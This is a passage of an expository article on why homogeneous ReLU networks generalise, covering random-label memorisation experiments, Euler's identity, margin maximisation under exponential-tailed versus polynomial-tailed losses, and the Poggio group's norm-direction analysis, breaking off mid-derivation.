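# Why homogeneous ReLU networks generalise: the role of the loss function in their implicit bias

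## The overfitting puzzle and the terms needed to follow it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs agree with a set of labelled examples. A network generalises if it then labels new examples correctly. It overfits if it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones.

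Networks used in practice often have far more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, but most of them generalise poorly, as Vardi (2022) notes in the short survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Training nevertheless tends to end at a setting that generalises well. When a training procedure favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, without any explicit penalty, researchers call this preference its implicit bias. From about 2018, one line of work traced the implicit bias of a simple family of networks to the loss function, the formula that measures during training how wrong the outputs are.

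The surprise comes from statistical learning theory, which gives an upper bound on the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its error on new data. The bound depends on the capacity of the model class, which is roughly how flexibly its functions can fit arbitrary labels. If the class can't fit arbitrary labels, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, so the theory suggests using a network just large enough to capture the pattern.

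### Networks that memorise and still predict

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) tested that advice on networks with one hidden layer, a row of units between input and output. The researchers trained increasingly wide networks on two standard image collections, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, with the images shrunk to 100 pixels. On MNIST, 32 hidden units, or about 3,500 weights, were enough to reach zero training error. Extra units could not improve the fit, but the test error kept falling as they were added, even when the weights outnumbered the training examples. On the classical view, it should have risen. In a smaller experiment with 2,000 training images, the researchers randomly changed 5% of the labels to provoke overfitting and still saw no significant overfitting.

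Two years later Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. They then trained standard networks without changing any settings. The labels had no relation to the images, yet the networks fitted them almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, where guessing would score 10, for networks trained without explicit regularisation (weight penalties, altered copies of the images and similar devices against overfitting).

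| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

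The same Inception network, with about 33 weights per image, can therefore memorise noise and also correctly classify nearly 86% of unseen photographs. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples of dimension d. For their version of CIFAR-10, this is roughly 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

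Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the random-label results rule out one solution to the puzzle, that training reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express and the classical limits apply to that part. In a class of low capacity, training error and true error must be close. With random labels, the true error is that of guessing, so the training error should also have been high, but it was close to zero.

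Explicit regularisation does not explain generalisation either. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) together raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but too small to explain why the network generalises. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where removing all regularisers reduced test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, but that is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

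### Architecture, optimiser or loss

If neither network size nor an explicit penalty explains the result, the cause may be the architecture, the optimiser or the loss function.

The table already gives evidence that architecture affects generalisation. All four networks fit the true labels perfectly and have between 1.2 and 1.8 million weights, yet their test accuracies differ by 35 points. No regulariser in the CIFAR-10 experiments made nearly as large a difference. Whatever the optimiser and the loss contribute, they do not make a fully connected network as good at classifying photographs as a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the image.

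Neyshabur and colleagues suspected that the optimiser limits overfitting. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and they proposed that it ends at solutions of low "complexity", perhaps of small norm (the length of the weight vector). In *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017) developed this idea by building a different optimiser, Path-SGD, which did better than ordinary gradient descent on several benchmarks. This result supports their proposal. The earlier experiments fit it a little less well, because conjugate gradient, a quite different method, gave almost the same results as stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

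For linear models, the optimiser's role is easy to derive. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of some training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the targets exactly. This is the minimum-norm solution, the smallest weight vector that fits. Zhang and colleagues gave this argument but also found that, on MNIST, a preprocessing step halved the test error of such a model from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. The comparison is loose because the two norms belong to different representations of the images, but it shows that a smaller norm was not a reliable sign of a better model.

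The argument also assumes that training reaches an exact fit with finite weights, which never happens with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Neyshabur and colleagues noted in a footnote that once the data are fitted, larger weights can always reduce the loss further, so the weights grow without bound. They treated this growth as a nuisance and flattened the loss to exactly zero for very confident correct answers. *Theory IIIb*, a 2018 paper on generalisation in deep networks, treated the same growth as the explanation. For deep networks, the argument that credits the loss function begins with that paper.

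Any of these answers also requires showing that the kind of solution training prefers predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues find that much of the literature omits this step. Classical theorems tie generalisation to the capacity of a whole class of models, whereas the newer accounts appeal to a property of the single trained model, such as a low norm, and call it simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem showing that such simplicity leads to good predictions. The property at issue for the loss function is a wide margin, which has more theoretical support than most because there are bounds on test error in terms of the margin. Vardi cautions, however, that it is unclear how tight these bounds are for deep networks.

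### ReLU networks and homogeneity

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function σ(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU network with L layers alternates it with matrices of weights:

f(θ; x) = W_L σ(W_(L−1) σ( … σ(W_1 x) … ))

Here x is the input and θ is the vector of all the weights. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and the network outputs a single number whose sign is the predicted class.

If c is positive, σ(cz) = cσ(z). Multiply every weight by c, and each layer contributes one factor of c, which passes through the ReLUs unchanged. The output is therefore multiplied by c once per layer:

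f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x) for every c > 0

A network with this property is positively homogeneous of order L. Since c^L is positive, scaling the weights never changes the sign of an output or, with several classes, which score is highest. The classifications therefore depend only on the weight direction θ/‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weight vector. The norm affects only how large the outputs are.

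This scaling is easy to confuse with another that ReLU networks allow, which Neyshabur and colleagues used. Multiplying the weights entering a hidden unit by a positive constant c and dividing those leaving it by c changes the weight direction but not the output, so different directions can compute the same function.

Homogeneity has a consequence on which nearly all the later proofs rely. Differentiate both sides of the equation above with respect to c. The left side gives the inner product of θ with the gradient of f at cθ, and the right side gives L c^(L−1) f(θ; x). Now set c = 1:

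⟨θ, ∇f(θ; x)⟩ = L f(θ; x)

By Euler's identity for homogeneous functions, the inner product of the weights with the gradient of the output is L times the output. For example, a two-layer ReLU network with one hidden unit, incoming weight a > 0 and outgoing weight b has output ab at the input x = 1. The gradient with respect to (a, b) is (b, a), so the inner product is ab + ba = 2ab, which matches the identity with L = 2.

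*Theory IIIb* derives the identity another way, one layer at a time. Because a ReLU satisfies σ(z) = σ′(z)z, multiplying each weight in any one layer by the derivative of f with respect to that weight and summing the products gives f. Adding up all L layers gives L f. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) has the same result with a factor of L + 1, because its L doesn't count the output layer.

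The ReLU has a kink at zero, where the derivative does not exist. Theorists therefore use a generalised gradient, built from the gradients at nearby points, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that Euler's identity still holds for ReLU networks with this gradient. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, point out that homogeneity and Euler's identity imply each other, and they use the error in the identity to measure how far a network is from homogeneous.

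Plenty of ordinary networks do have such an error. Many contain bias terms, constants added to a layer's values before the ReLU (these have nothing to do with implicit bias). Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give a two-layer example with biases b₁ and b₂:

f = w₂ σ(w₁x + b₁) + b₂

Multiplying all four parameters by c scales the first term by c². The bias b₁ doesn't prevent this, because it scales by c just as w₁x does. But b₂ also scales only by c, so the output as a whole does not scale by a single power of c. Biases after the first layer cause the same mismatch in deeper networks.

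Residual connections, which add a layer's unweighted input to its output, also mix terms that grow at different rates as the weights are scaled up. Normalisation layers rescale a layer's values to a standard size, which cancels any scaling of the weights just before them. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by a factor still multiplies the output by a power of that factor, but the power is no longer the number of layers. Kunin and colleagues handle all these cases by letting each parameter have its own scaling rate, which yields a modified Euler identity.

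The networks that raised the puzzle were not strictly homogeneous. The small Inception and the small AlexNet both had normalisation layers, and the parameter count of the smallest fully connected network implies that it had biases. Cai and colleagues say that non-homogeneous networks are arguably more common in deep learning. Homogeneity also does not prevent memorisation. The network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels has biases only in its first layer and is homogeneous of order 2.

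### Losses and margins

For one training example with label y, write u = y f(θ; x). This is the example's margin. It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and larger when the output lies further on the correct side of zero. With several classes the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score. The losses that matter here are functions of u:

- the exponential loss, e^(−u);
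- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), which is cross-entropy for two classes;
- the square loss, (f − y)², which for labels of +1 and −1 equals (u − 1)².

The exponential and logistic losses, and cross-entropy in general, are exponential-type, meaning that they fall like e^(−u) as u grows and never reach zero. A polynomial-tailed loss also keeps falling, but more slowly, like a power of 1/u. The square loss is zero at u = 1 and rises again beyond it, so it penalises even correct predictions when u is greater than 1.

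Training data are separable if the model can classify every example correctly, and linearly separable if a linear model can. The margin of a dataset is the smallest margin of any example in it. Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network can make a positive margin arbitrarily large, so its size alone is not very informative. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore use the normalised margin, which is the dataset's margin divided by ‖θ‖^L. Scaling the weights by c multiplies both the margin and ‖θ‖^L by c^L, so the ratio does not change.

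Maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, which is the maximum-margin problem. For the network with one hidden unit and a single example at x = 1 with label +1, this means minimising a² + b² subject to ab ≥ 1. The solution with positive weights is a = b = 1, which has a normalised margin of 1/2. The weights a = 2 and b = 1/2 compute the same function, but their normalised margin is only about 0.24. The normalised margin therefore depends on the weights as well as the function they compute, which matters when asking whether a large normalised margin should mean good predictions.

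Proofs in this field often use gradient flow in place of gradient descent. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, so the weights θ change continuously according to dθ/dt = −∇Loss(θ).

### What happens when the weights double

A two-layer ReLU network with a = b = 1 gives output 1 on an example labelled +1. Doubling all its weights multiplies the output by 2² = 4. The table shows this and two other scalings.

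| Weights multiplied by | Output | Logistic loss | Square loss | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.576 | 0.563 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0000001 | 225 | 0.5 |

The predicted class is the same in every row, but the loss changes. Doubling the weights lowers the logistic loss from 0.313 to 0.018, and doubling them again lowers it further. The square loss is already 0 for the original network, and doubling the weights raises it to 9.

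Gradient descent does not double weights at a stroke, but Euler's identity gives the rate at which they grow. Under gradient flow, with a loss ℓ(u) summed over the training examples,

d/dt (½‖θ‖²) = −⟨θ, ∇Loss(θ)⟩ = −L Σ ℓ′(u) u

*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) derives this relation from how the network responds to scaling. For the logistic loss, each example contributes L u/(1 + e^u), which is positive whenever the network classifies the example correctly. Once the network classifies all the training examples correctly, every example pushes the weights outwards. The push weakens as the margin grows, from 0.54 at output 1 to 0.14 at output 4 in the two-layer example.

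For the square loss, the contribution is 2L u(1 − u), where u is the output and the target is 1. The weights grow while the output is between 0 and the target, stop growing at the target, and shrink beyond it. For example, when L = 2 and u = 4, the contribution is −48.

A positive growth rate alone does not prove that the norm goes to infinity, because a quantity can keep increasing and still approach a finite limit. Lyu and Li complete the proof for the exponential loss. Once the total loss is below 1, every example is correctly classified, and the growth rate is at least L · Loss · log(1/Loss). If the norm stayed bounded, the outputs would be bounded too, and the loss could not approach zero. The growth rate would then stay above some fixed positive number, so the norm would grow without bound, a contradiction.

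Lengthening the weight vector does not, however, change the network's predictions. If cross-entropy improves performance on new examples after the network has fitted the training data, it must do so by changing the vector's direction as the vector grows. In a linear classifier trained on separable data, the vector turns towards the maximum-margin direction, and one can work through the whole process by hand.

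## Linear classifiers, 2003 to 2018: how the tail of the loss selects the maximum margin

A linear classifier outputs the inner product w·x of its weights w and the input x, so it is homogeneous of order 1. The points where the output is zero form a flat boundary between the two classes. If the classifier gets every training example right, its normalised margin is the distance from that boundary to the nearest example. To keep the formulas short, we flip the sign of every input whose label is −1. With these label-adjusted inputs, w·x is the example's margin.

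Statisticians knew the classifier with the largest normalised margin well before deep learning, under the name of the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). It solves the maximum-margin problem directly:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·x ≥ 1 for every training example

The support vectors are the examples for which w·x is exactly 1 at the solution. They lie closest to the boundary, and deleting all the other examples would leave the solution unchanged.

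The logistic loss imposes no such constraint, but it can lead to the same solution because of its tail, the part of the curve at large margins.

### Shrinking an explicit penalty to zero

In 2003 Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, studied classifiers trained with an explicit penalty on the weights:

minimise Σ ℓ(w·x) + λ‖w‖²

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They asked what happens to the direction of the solution as λ shrinks to zero. On separable data, they proved, it tends to the maximum-margin direction if

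ℓ((1 − ε)u) / ℓ(u) → ∞ as u → ∞, for every ε > 0

The condition requires that cutting the margin by any fixed percentage multiply the loss by a factor that grows without limit as the margin grows. The exponential loss meets this condition, because cutting a margin u by a fraction ε multiplies the loss by e^(εu). The logistic loss also meets it. The loss 1/u does not, because a 10% cut in the margin raises the loss by about 11%, however large the margin is.

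The proof compares two weight vectors of length 1 that both separate n examples, one with a normalised margin of 1 and the other with 0.9, after multiplying both by a large number c. Every example now has a margin of at least c under the better vector, so its total loss is at most nℓ(c). The worse vector has a total loss of at least ℓ(0.9c), from its worst example alone. Once ℓ(0.9c) is more than nℓ(c), the better vector has the lower total loss, whatever the margins of the other examples. With the exponential loss and 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, this happens when c reaches about 108. With the loss 1/u, the better vector may never have the lower total loss. A weaker penalty allows longer weight vectors, so as λ goes to zero, the comparison at large c decides the direction.

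A second version of the theorem covers losses that reach zero at a finite margin, such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), the usual loss for SVMs. Rosset and colleagues conjectured that the sufficient condition is also necessary for convex losses that vanish at infinity.

Part of their interest came from boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up many simple rules a little at a time. AdaBoost, the best-known version, in effect minimises the exponential loss by changing one weight at a time. They had shown earlier that boosting approximately follows the solutions of the penalised problem, with the sum of the absolute values of the weights replacing their squared length. Boosting for a long time therefore also leads towards a maximum margin, but with the size of the weights measured by this sum.

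They were less sure that maximum-margin classifiers predict best. Statistical intuition and some experiments suggested that a moderate penalty works better than one that shrinks to zero, although these classifiers also did reasonably well in many cases. They called the question an intriguing research topic.

### Gradient descent without a penalty

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, removed the penalty altogether. Their theorem covers any linearly separable dataset, any smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

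w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the SVM solution and ρ(t) is a remainder. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. In the exceptional cases, which have probability zero when the data come from a continuous distribution, it grows at most like log log t. Either way the first term eventually dwarfs it, and the weight direction tends to that of ŵ.

*GD's Implicit Bias on Separable Data*, a blog post, emphasises that once the weight vector separates the data, it does not have to turn to minimise the loss, because growing longer is enough. It turns because of how gradient descent weights the examples.

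With the exponential loss, moving slightly from any finite w along a vector that separates the data lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with small steps still drives the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if every example's margin goes to infinity. Soudry and colleagues prove this without assuming that the loss is convex.

Each step adds to the weights

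η Σ e^(−w·x) x

where η is the step size. Every example enters in proportion to e raised to minus its margin. Suppose one example has a margin of 5 and another a margin of 6. The first counts e, or 2.7, times as much as the second. If the weights double in length without turning, the margins become 10 and 12, and the factor rises to 7.4. If the weights grow tenfold, the margins are 50 and 60, and the first example counts about 22,000 times as much. Lengthening the weight vector therefore concentrates the gradient on the examples with the smallest margins, which are the worst-classified ones.

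Late in training, then, each step is almost entirely a sum of the examples nearest the boundary, with positive coefficients. The weight vector is the starting point plus all the steps so far. Since it has grown very long, the starting point and the early steps make up a negligible part of it, and its limiting direction is also a positive combination of the nearest examples. Rescale that limit so that its smallest margin is 1. The result satisfies

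w = Σ αx, where α ≥ 0 for every example and α = 0 unless w·x = 1

These, together with w·x ≥ 1 for all examples, are the KKT conditions of the SVM problem. The problem is convex, so a point that satisfies them is the solution.

This sketch assumes that the direction converges. The full proof substitutes ŵ log t + ρ(t) into the update rule and shows that the remainder ρ(t) grows too slowly to affect the limiting direction. The same substitution explains why the weights grow as log t. If the weights are ŵ log t, a support vector has a margin of log t, so its contribution to the next step is scaled by e^(−log t) = 1/t. Summing 1/t over the steps gives log t again. For an example whose margin under ŵ is 2, the factor is 1/t², which has a finite sum, so its total effect on the weights stays bounded while that of the support vectors keeps growing.

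The theorem identifies the limiting direction, so one can apply the margin-based bounds on test error to it, as Vardi notes. The theorem concerns only gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did not reach the same direction in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues.

The theorem applies to classifiers with an intercept, a constant b added to the output, if one treats b as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. Gradient descent then leads to the solution that minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard SVM minimises only ‖w‖², so the two boundaries generally differ.

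### A two-point example

Suppose the training set consists of two label-adjusted points, (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their margins are 2w₁ and w₂. The SVM solution is the shortest vector with 2w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1, which is ŵ = (½, 1). Its direction is (1, 2) and its normalised margin is 1/‖ŵ‖ ≈ 0.894.

Under the exponential loss, e^(−2w₁) + e^(−w₂), gradient flow treats the two weights separately:

dw₁/dt = 2e^(−2w₁) and dw₂/dt = e^(−w₂)

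Starting from zero, the solutions are

w₁ = ½ log(1 + 4t) and w₂ = log(1 + t)

For large t these are close to ½ log t + log 2 and log t. This matches the theorem, with ŵ = (½, 1) and a remainder that tends to (log 2, 0). The direction therefore tends to that of (1, 2), which is the maximum-margin direction.

At zero weights the two examples count equally, so the weights first move along their sum, (2, 1). This direction favours the longer input and has a normalised margin of only 0.447. As training continues, the first example's margin grows larger than the second's, its factor in the gradient falls, and the weight vector turns towards the maximum-margin direction.

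| Time t | Weights | Loss | Normalised margin | Shortfall from 0.894 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.69) | 0.70 | 0.653 | 0.242 |
| 100 | (3.00, 4.62) | 0.012 | 0.839 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | (5.30, 9.21) | 0.00012 | 0.867 | 0.028 |
| 100,000,000 | (9.90, 18.42) | 0.000000012 | 0.881 | 0.014 |

The starting point doesn't change the direction the vector eventually approaches. If w₁ starts at some other value a, then w₁ = ½ log(e^(2a) + 4t), and the e^(2a) term matters less as t grows, though a large a can delay the turn for a long time.

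Now replace the exponential loss with 1/u, so that the total loss is 1/(2w₁) + 1/w₂. This is infinite at zero weights, so let both weights start at some positive value. Gradient flow gives

dw₁/dt = 1/(2w₁²) and dw₂/dt = 1/w₂²

and therefore w₁³ grows like 3t/2 and w₂³ like 3t. The ratio w₂/w₁ tends to 2^(1/3), about 1.26, where the maximum margin needs 2. The direction settles at (1, 1.26), with a normalised margin of 0.78.

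The two losses balance the examples differently. For the weights to keep moving in a fixed direction, the gradient must combine the two examples in a fixed proportion. For the direction (1, 2), the second example must count four times as much as the first. Under the exponential loss, this happens when the first margin is larger than the second by log 4, or about 1.39. This difference stays constant while both margins grow, so their ratio approaches 1. Under the loss 1/u, an example counts in proportion to 1/u², so a fixed proportion between the examples requires a fixed ratio between their margins. One margin therefore stays larger than the other by the same percentage however long training lasts.

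Steeper powers come closer. For the loss u^(−b), the same calculation gives a limiting ratio of 2^(b/(b+2)). With b = 10 this is 1.78, and it reaches 2 only as b goes to infinity. (The square loss, for comparison, has its minimum at exactly (½, 1) on these two points, which is also the maximum-margin direction.)

### Slow turning and rising validation loss

In the table, the loss falls about a hundredfold between t = 100 and t = 10,000, while the shortfall in the margin only halves. Each further halving requires squaring the training time, so the next comes at t = 100,000,000. Soudry and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers the loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the shortfall in the margin and the distance between the weight direction and its limit shrink only like 1/log t. They also construct a dataset on which these rates are exact. Bao (2026) shows in *Non-asymptotic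 implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* that the weight direction can roughly agree with its limit much sooner.

The slow rate is a possible reason to keep training after the training error reaches zero and the loss is tiny, since the margin may still be widening. The growth of the weights also explains how the average validation loss can rise without limit even while the number of mistakes falls. Suppose the maximum-margin classifier gets a validation example wrong, with ŵ·x = −m. As the weights grow like ŵ log t, the logistic loss on that example grows like m log t.

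Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss, momentum and a constant learning rate, but no regularisation.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
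| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Judged by the loss alone, the network would have appeared to be overfitting. The figures are weaker evidence that a slowly widening margin improves predictions, because nearly all of the fall in error came by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images. Ten times as much training after that reduced the error by 0.2 percentage points. The network was also not linear, so the theorem does not apply to it as a whole.

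### Which tails lead to the maximum margin

The logistic and exponential losses have nearly identical tails, but gradient descent can also find the maximum margin with heavier ones. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction if the slope of the loss eventually falls faster than every power of 1/u. A tail like e^(−√u) meets this condition, although it falls far more slowly than e^(−u). With a polynomial tail, gradient descent may converge to a different direction, as in the two-point example.

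The proof requires technical conditions on the loss and assumes that the weights and the gradients each converge in direction. Under these assumptions, the result extends to deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no ReLUs between them. The condition on the loss implies the one that Rosset and colleagues had found for vanishing penalties, but it was unclear whether the converse holds.

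Among losses that reach the maximum margin, those with an exponential tail converge fastest when the step size is fixed, and the margin falls short of the maximum by order 1/log t. Tails of the form e^(−u^ν) with ν between 0.25 and 1 give the same order but worse constants. For a steeper tail such as e^(−u²), the guaranteed rate slows to 1/√(log t). Nacson and colleagues suggest this may help explain why practitioners prefer exponential-type losses, though they found the result surprising and had no intuitive explanation for it.

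Much of the slowness comes from the vanishing gradient, and larger steps can make up for it. If each step is proportional to the gradient divided by the current loss, with a factor that shrinks like 1/√t, the shortfall for the exponential loss drops to order (log t)/√t. Nacson and colleagues tried a similar normalisation on neural networks. On MNIST, it lowered the test error of a two-layer ReLU network from 1.91% with ordinary gradient descent to 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error of a 28-layer residual network from 9.90% to 6.93%, though stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay reached 4.45%. The gains over ordinary gradient descent may not come from the margin alone, because on MNIST ordinary gradient descent also stalled at a higher training loss.

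Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, connected the results on gradient descent with the older ones on explicit penalties. The regularisation path is traced by the weight vector with the lowest loss among those of length at most B, as B grows. It depends on the loss and the data but not on the optimiser. For separable data and any convex, strictly decreasing loss, gradient descent with small steps has a limiting direction exactly when the regularisation path has one, and the two directions are the same.

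One half of the proof is geometric. As long as gradient descent keeps the weights within length B, their loss is no lower than that of the path's solution at B. For a convex loss, each step therefore leaves the weights no further from that solution. If gradient descent and the path went in different directions, the weights would eventually have to move away from some solution on the path while still within its length, which is a contradiction.

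This equivalence makes it possible to study the tail without following the optimiser. Exponential tails give the maximum margin. Polynomial tails always give a limiting direction, but its margin can be poor. For the loss u^(−b), Ji and colleagues construct datasets of n examples on which the maximum margin stays constant as n grows, while the margin that training reaches shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)). With b = 1, the margin that training reaches is ten times smaller when there are a hundred times as many examples.

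The cause is the large number of easy examples. If we add a third point, (2, 1), to the two-point example, its margin under ŵ is 2, twice that of the other two. It is therefore not a support vector, and the limit under the exponential loss remains (1, 2). Under 1/u, the extra point pulls the direction towards itself, and the normalised margin drops from 0.78 to 0.76. With 100 copies of the point, it drops to 0.51. Ji and colleagues show the same effect in a figure with three clouds of points, where one cloud far from the boundary pulls the classifiers trained with polynomial tails away from the maximum margin but does not move the one trained with the exponential loss.

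If the inputs have length at most 1, the maximum margin is γ, and the path of a convex, strictly decreasing loss has a limiting direction, then that direction still has a margin of at least γ²/(2n). But a limiting direction need not exist. Ji and colleagues built a convex, decreasing loss that switches between e^(−u) and 1/u infinitely often, at points chosen so that the direction keeps oscillating.

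They did not think poor margins fully explained why practitioners avoid losses with polynomial tails. The theory also treats the logistic and exponential losses alike, but practitioners mostly use the logistic loss and cross-entropy.

### More than two classes

Most networks choose among several classes. A linear classifier for K classes has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The corresponding SVM minimises the sum of the squared lengths of these vectors while requiring the correct score to exceed every other score by at least 1 on every training example. Soudry and colleagues extended their theorem to this case, showing that under cross-entropy each class's weight vector grows like log t times the corresponding vector in the SVM solution.

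Ravi, Scott and colleagues (2024) extended the result to a wider family of losses in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data*. They write the loss as a function of the K − 1 differences between the correct class's score and each of the other scores. The exponential-tail condition then applies to each difference separately. When all the differences are large, the slope of the loss with respect to a difference u must be close to −c·e^(−u) for some positive constant c. Cross-entropy satisfies this condition, as does the sum of the logistic losses of the differences.

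Unlike the two-class theorem, the proof requires the loss to be convex and a certain system of equations, which fixes the bounded remainder, to have a solution. Soudry and colleagues had proved that a solution exists for almost all two-class datasets, but had assumed it for several classes. Ravi and colleagues conjecture that one exists for almost all multiclass datasets too, and found one in each of the 2,000 random datasets they tested. They leave open how losses with polynomial tails behave with several classes. Other work on the multiclass case studies different optimisers, including Adam in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025), and bounds on the loss on new data. Schliserman and Koren (2025), in *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification*, prove such bounds for losses that decay to zero,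 and find that the rates depend strongly on how the loss combines the K − 1 differences.

Soudry and colleagues could apply their theorem directly to ReLU networks only in a special case. Gradient descent must train only one layer and drive the loss to zero, and from some point on, no ReLU may switch between zero and positive on any training example. The output is then linear in that layer's weights, and the direction of those weights tends to the solution of the layer's own maximum-margin problem. When all the layers train together, the output contains products of weights from different layers, so the maximum-margin problem is no longer convex, and a point can meet the KKT conditions without being the optimum.

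## 2018 to 2020: the claim that exponential-type losses hide a norm constraint in deep networks

In June 2018 a group around Tomaso Poggio at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines claimed to have extended the linear result to deep ReLU networks with all layers training at once. *Theory IIIb* tried to explain why a network's test error does not get worse when one adds neurons or trains for longer. The group argued that, under cross-entropy and similar losses, gradient descent changes the direction of each layer's weights much as it would if the layer's norm were held fixed. According to the abstract, the result "holds for exponential-type losses but not for the square loss".

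The group reworked the argument over the next two years. The conclusion stayed nearly the same, but the route to it changed completely.

### The first version: linearisation

The 2018 proof uses a linear approximation to the gradient flow equations near the end of training. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, such an approximation behaves qualitatively like the original near an equilibrium, provided that every small displacement either shrinks or grows exponentially. Neither the square loss nor the exponential loss meets this condition. With the square loss, a network with more weights than data points can move from one exact fit to another along a continuous path, and displacements along that path neither shrink nor grow. With the exponential loss, the equilibrium is infinitely far away. *Theory IIIb* deals with both problems by adding a small weight-decay term and then letting it shrink to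 zero.

The group concluded that with exponential-type losses each layer converges to a minimum-norm solution regardless of its initial weights, whereas with the square loss even a linear model does so only if its weights start near zero. They pictured the square loss as a valley with a flat floor and cross-entropy as a valley whose floor slopes gently down towards infinity. The weights keep growing along this slope, so the effect of their initial values becomes negligible in comparison.

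This proof has a serious weakness because the theorem matches the two flows only up to a continuous distortion of the weight space. Such a distortion preserves where trajectories lead but not lengths, and a minimum-norm solution is defined by its length. *Theory IIIb* concedes that the norm belongs to "new local parameters", which may differ from the network's own weights. The theorem also requires smooth functions, so the group replaced the ReLUs with polynomial approximations and called the difference a technicality. The appendix labels as a "Proposition" the statement that every layer converges to the minimum-norm solution regardless of its starting point, but the sentence before it calls the statement a conjecture.

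### Splitting each layer into a norm and a direction

Later versions rely on a change of variables, which *Theory IIIb* had used only in its appendices. Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Theory III*, and Poggio, Liao and Banburski (2020), in *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks*, treat the weight matrix of layer k as one long vector and write it as

W_k = ρ_k V_k, with ‖V_k‖ = 1

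so that ρ_k is the layer's norm and V_k its direction. Each norm passes through the ReLUs, which gives

f(W; x) = ρ f(V; x), where ρ = ρ_1 ρ_2 … ρ_L

Only the directions V_k affect the classifications. Multiplying the output f(V; x) of this normalised network by the label gives f̃, which is positive for a correctly classified example.

Two short calculations show how the norm and the direction change when W_k follows gradient flow. Differentiating ρ_k² = W_k · W_k and dividing by 2ρ_k gives

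dρ_k/dt = V_k · dW_k/dt

Differentiating V_k = W_k/ρ_k and substituting this result gives

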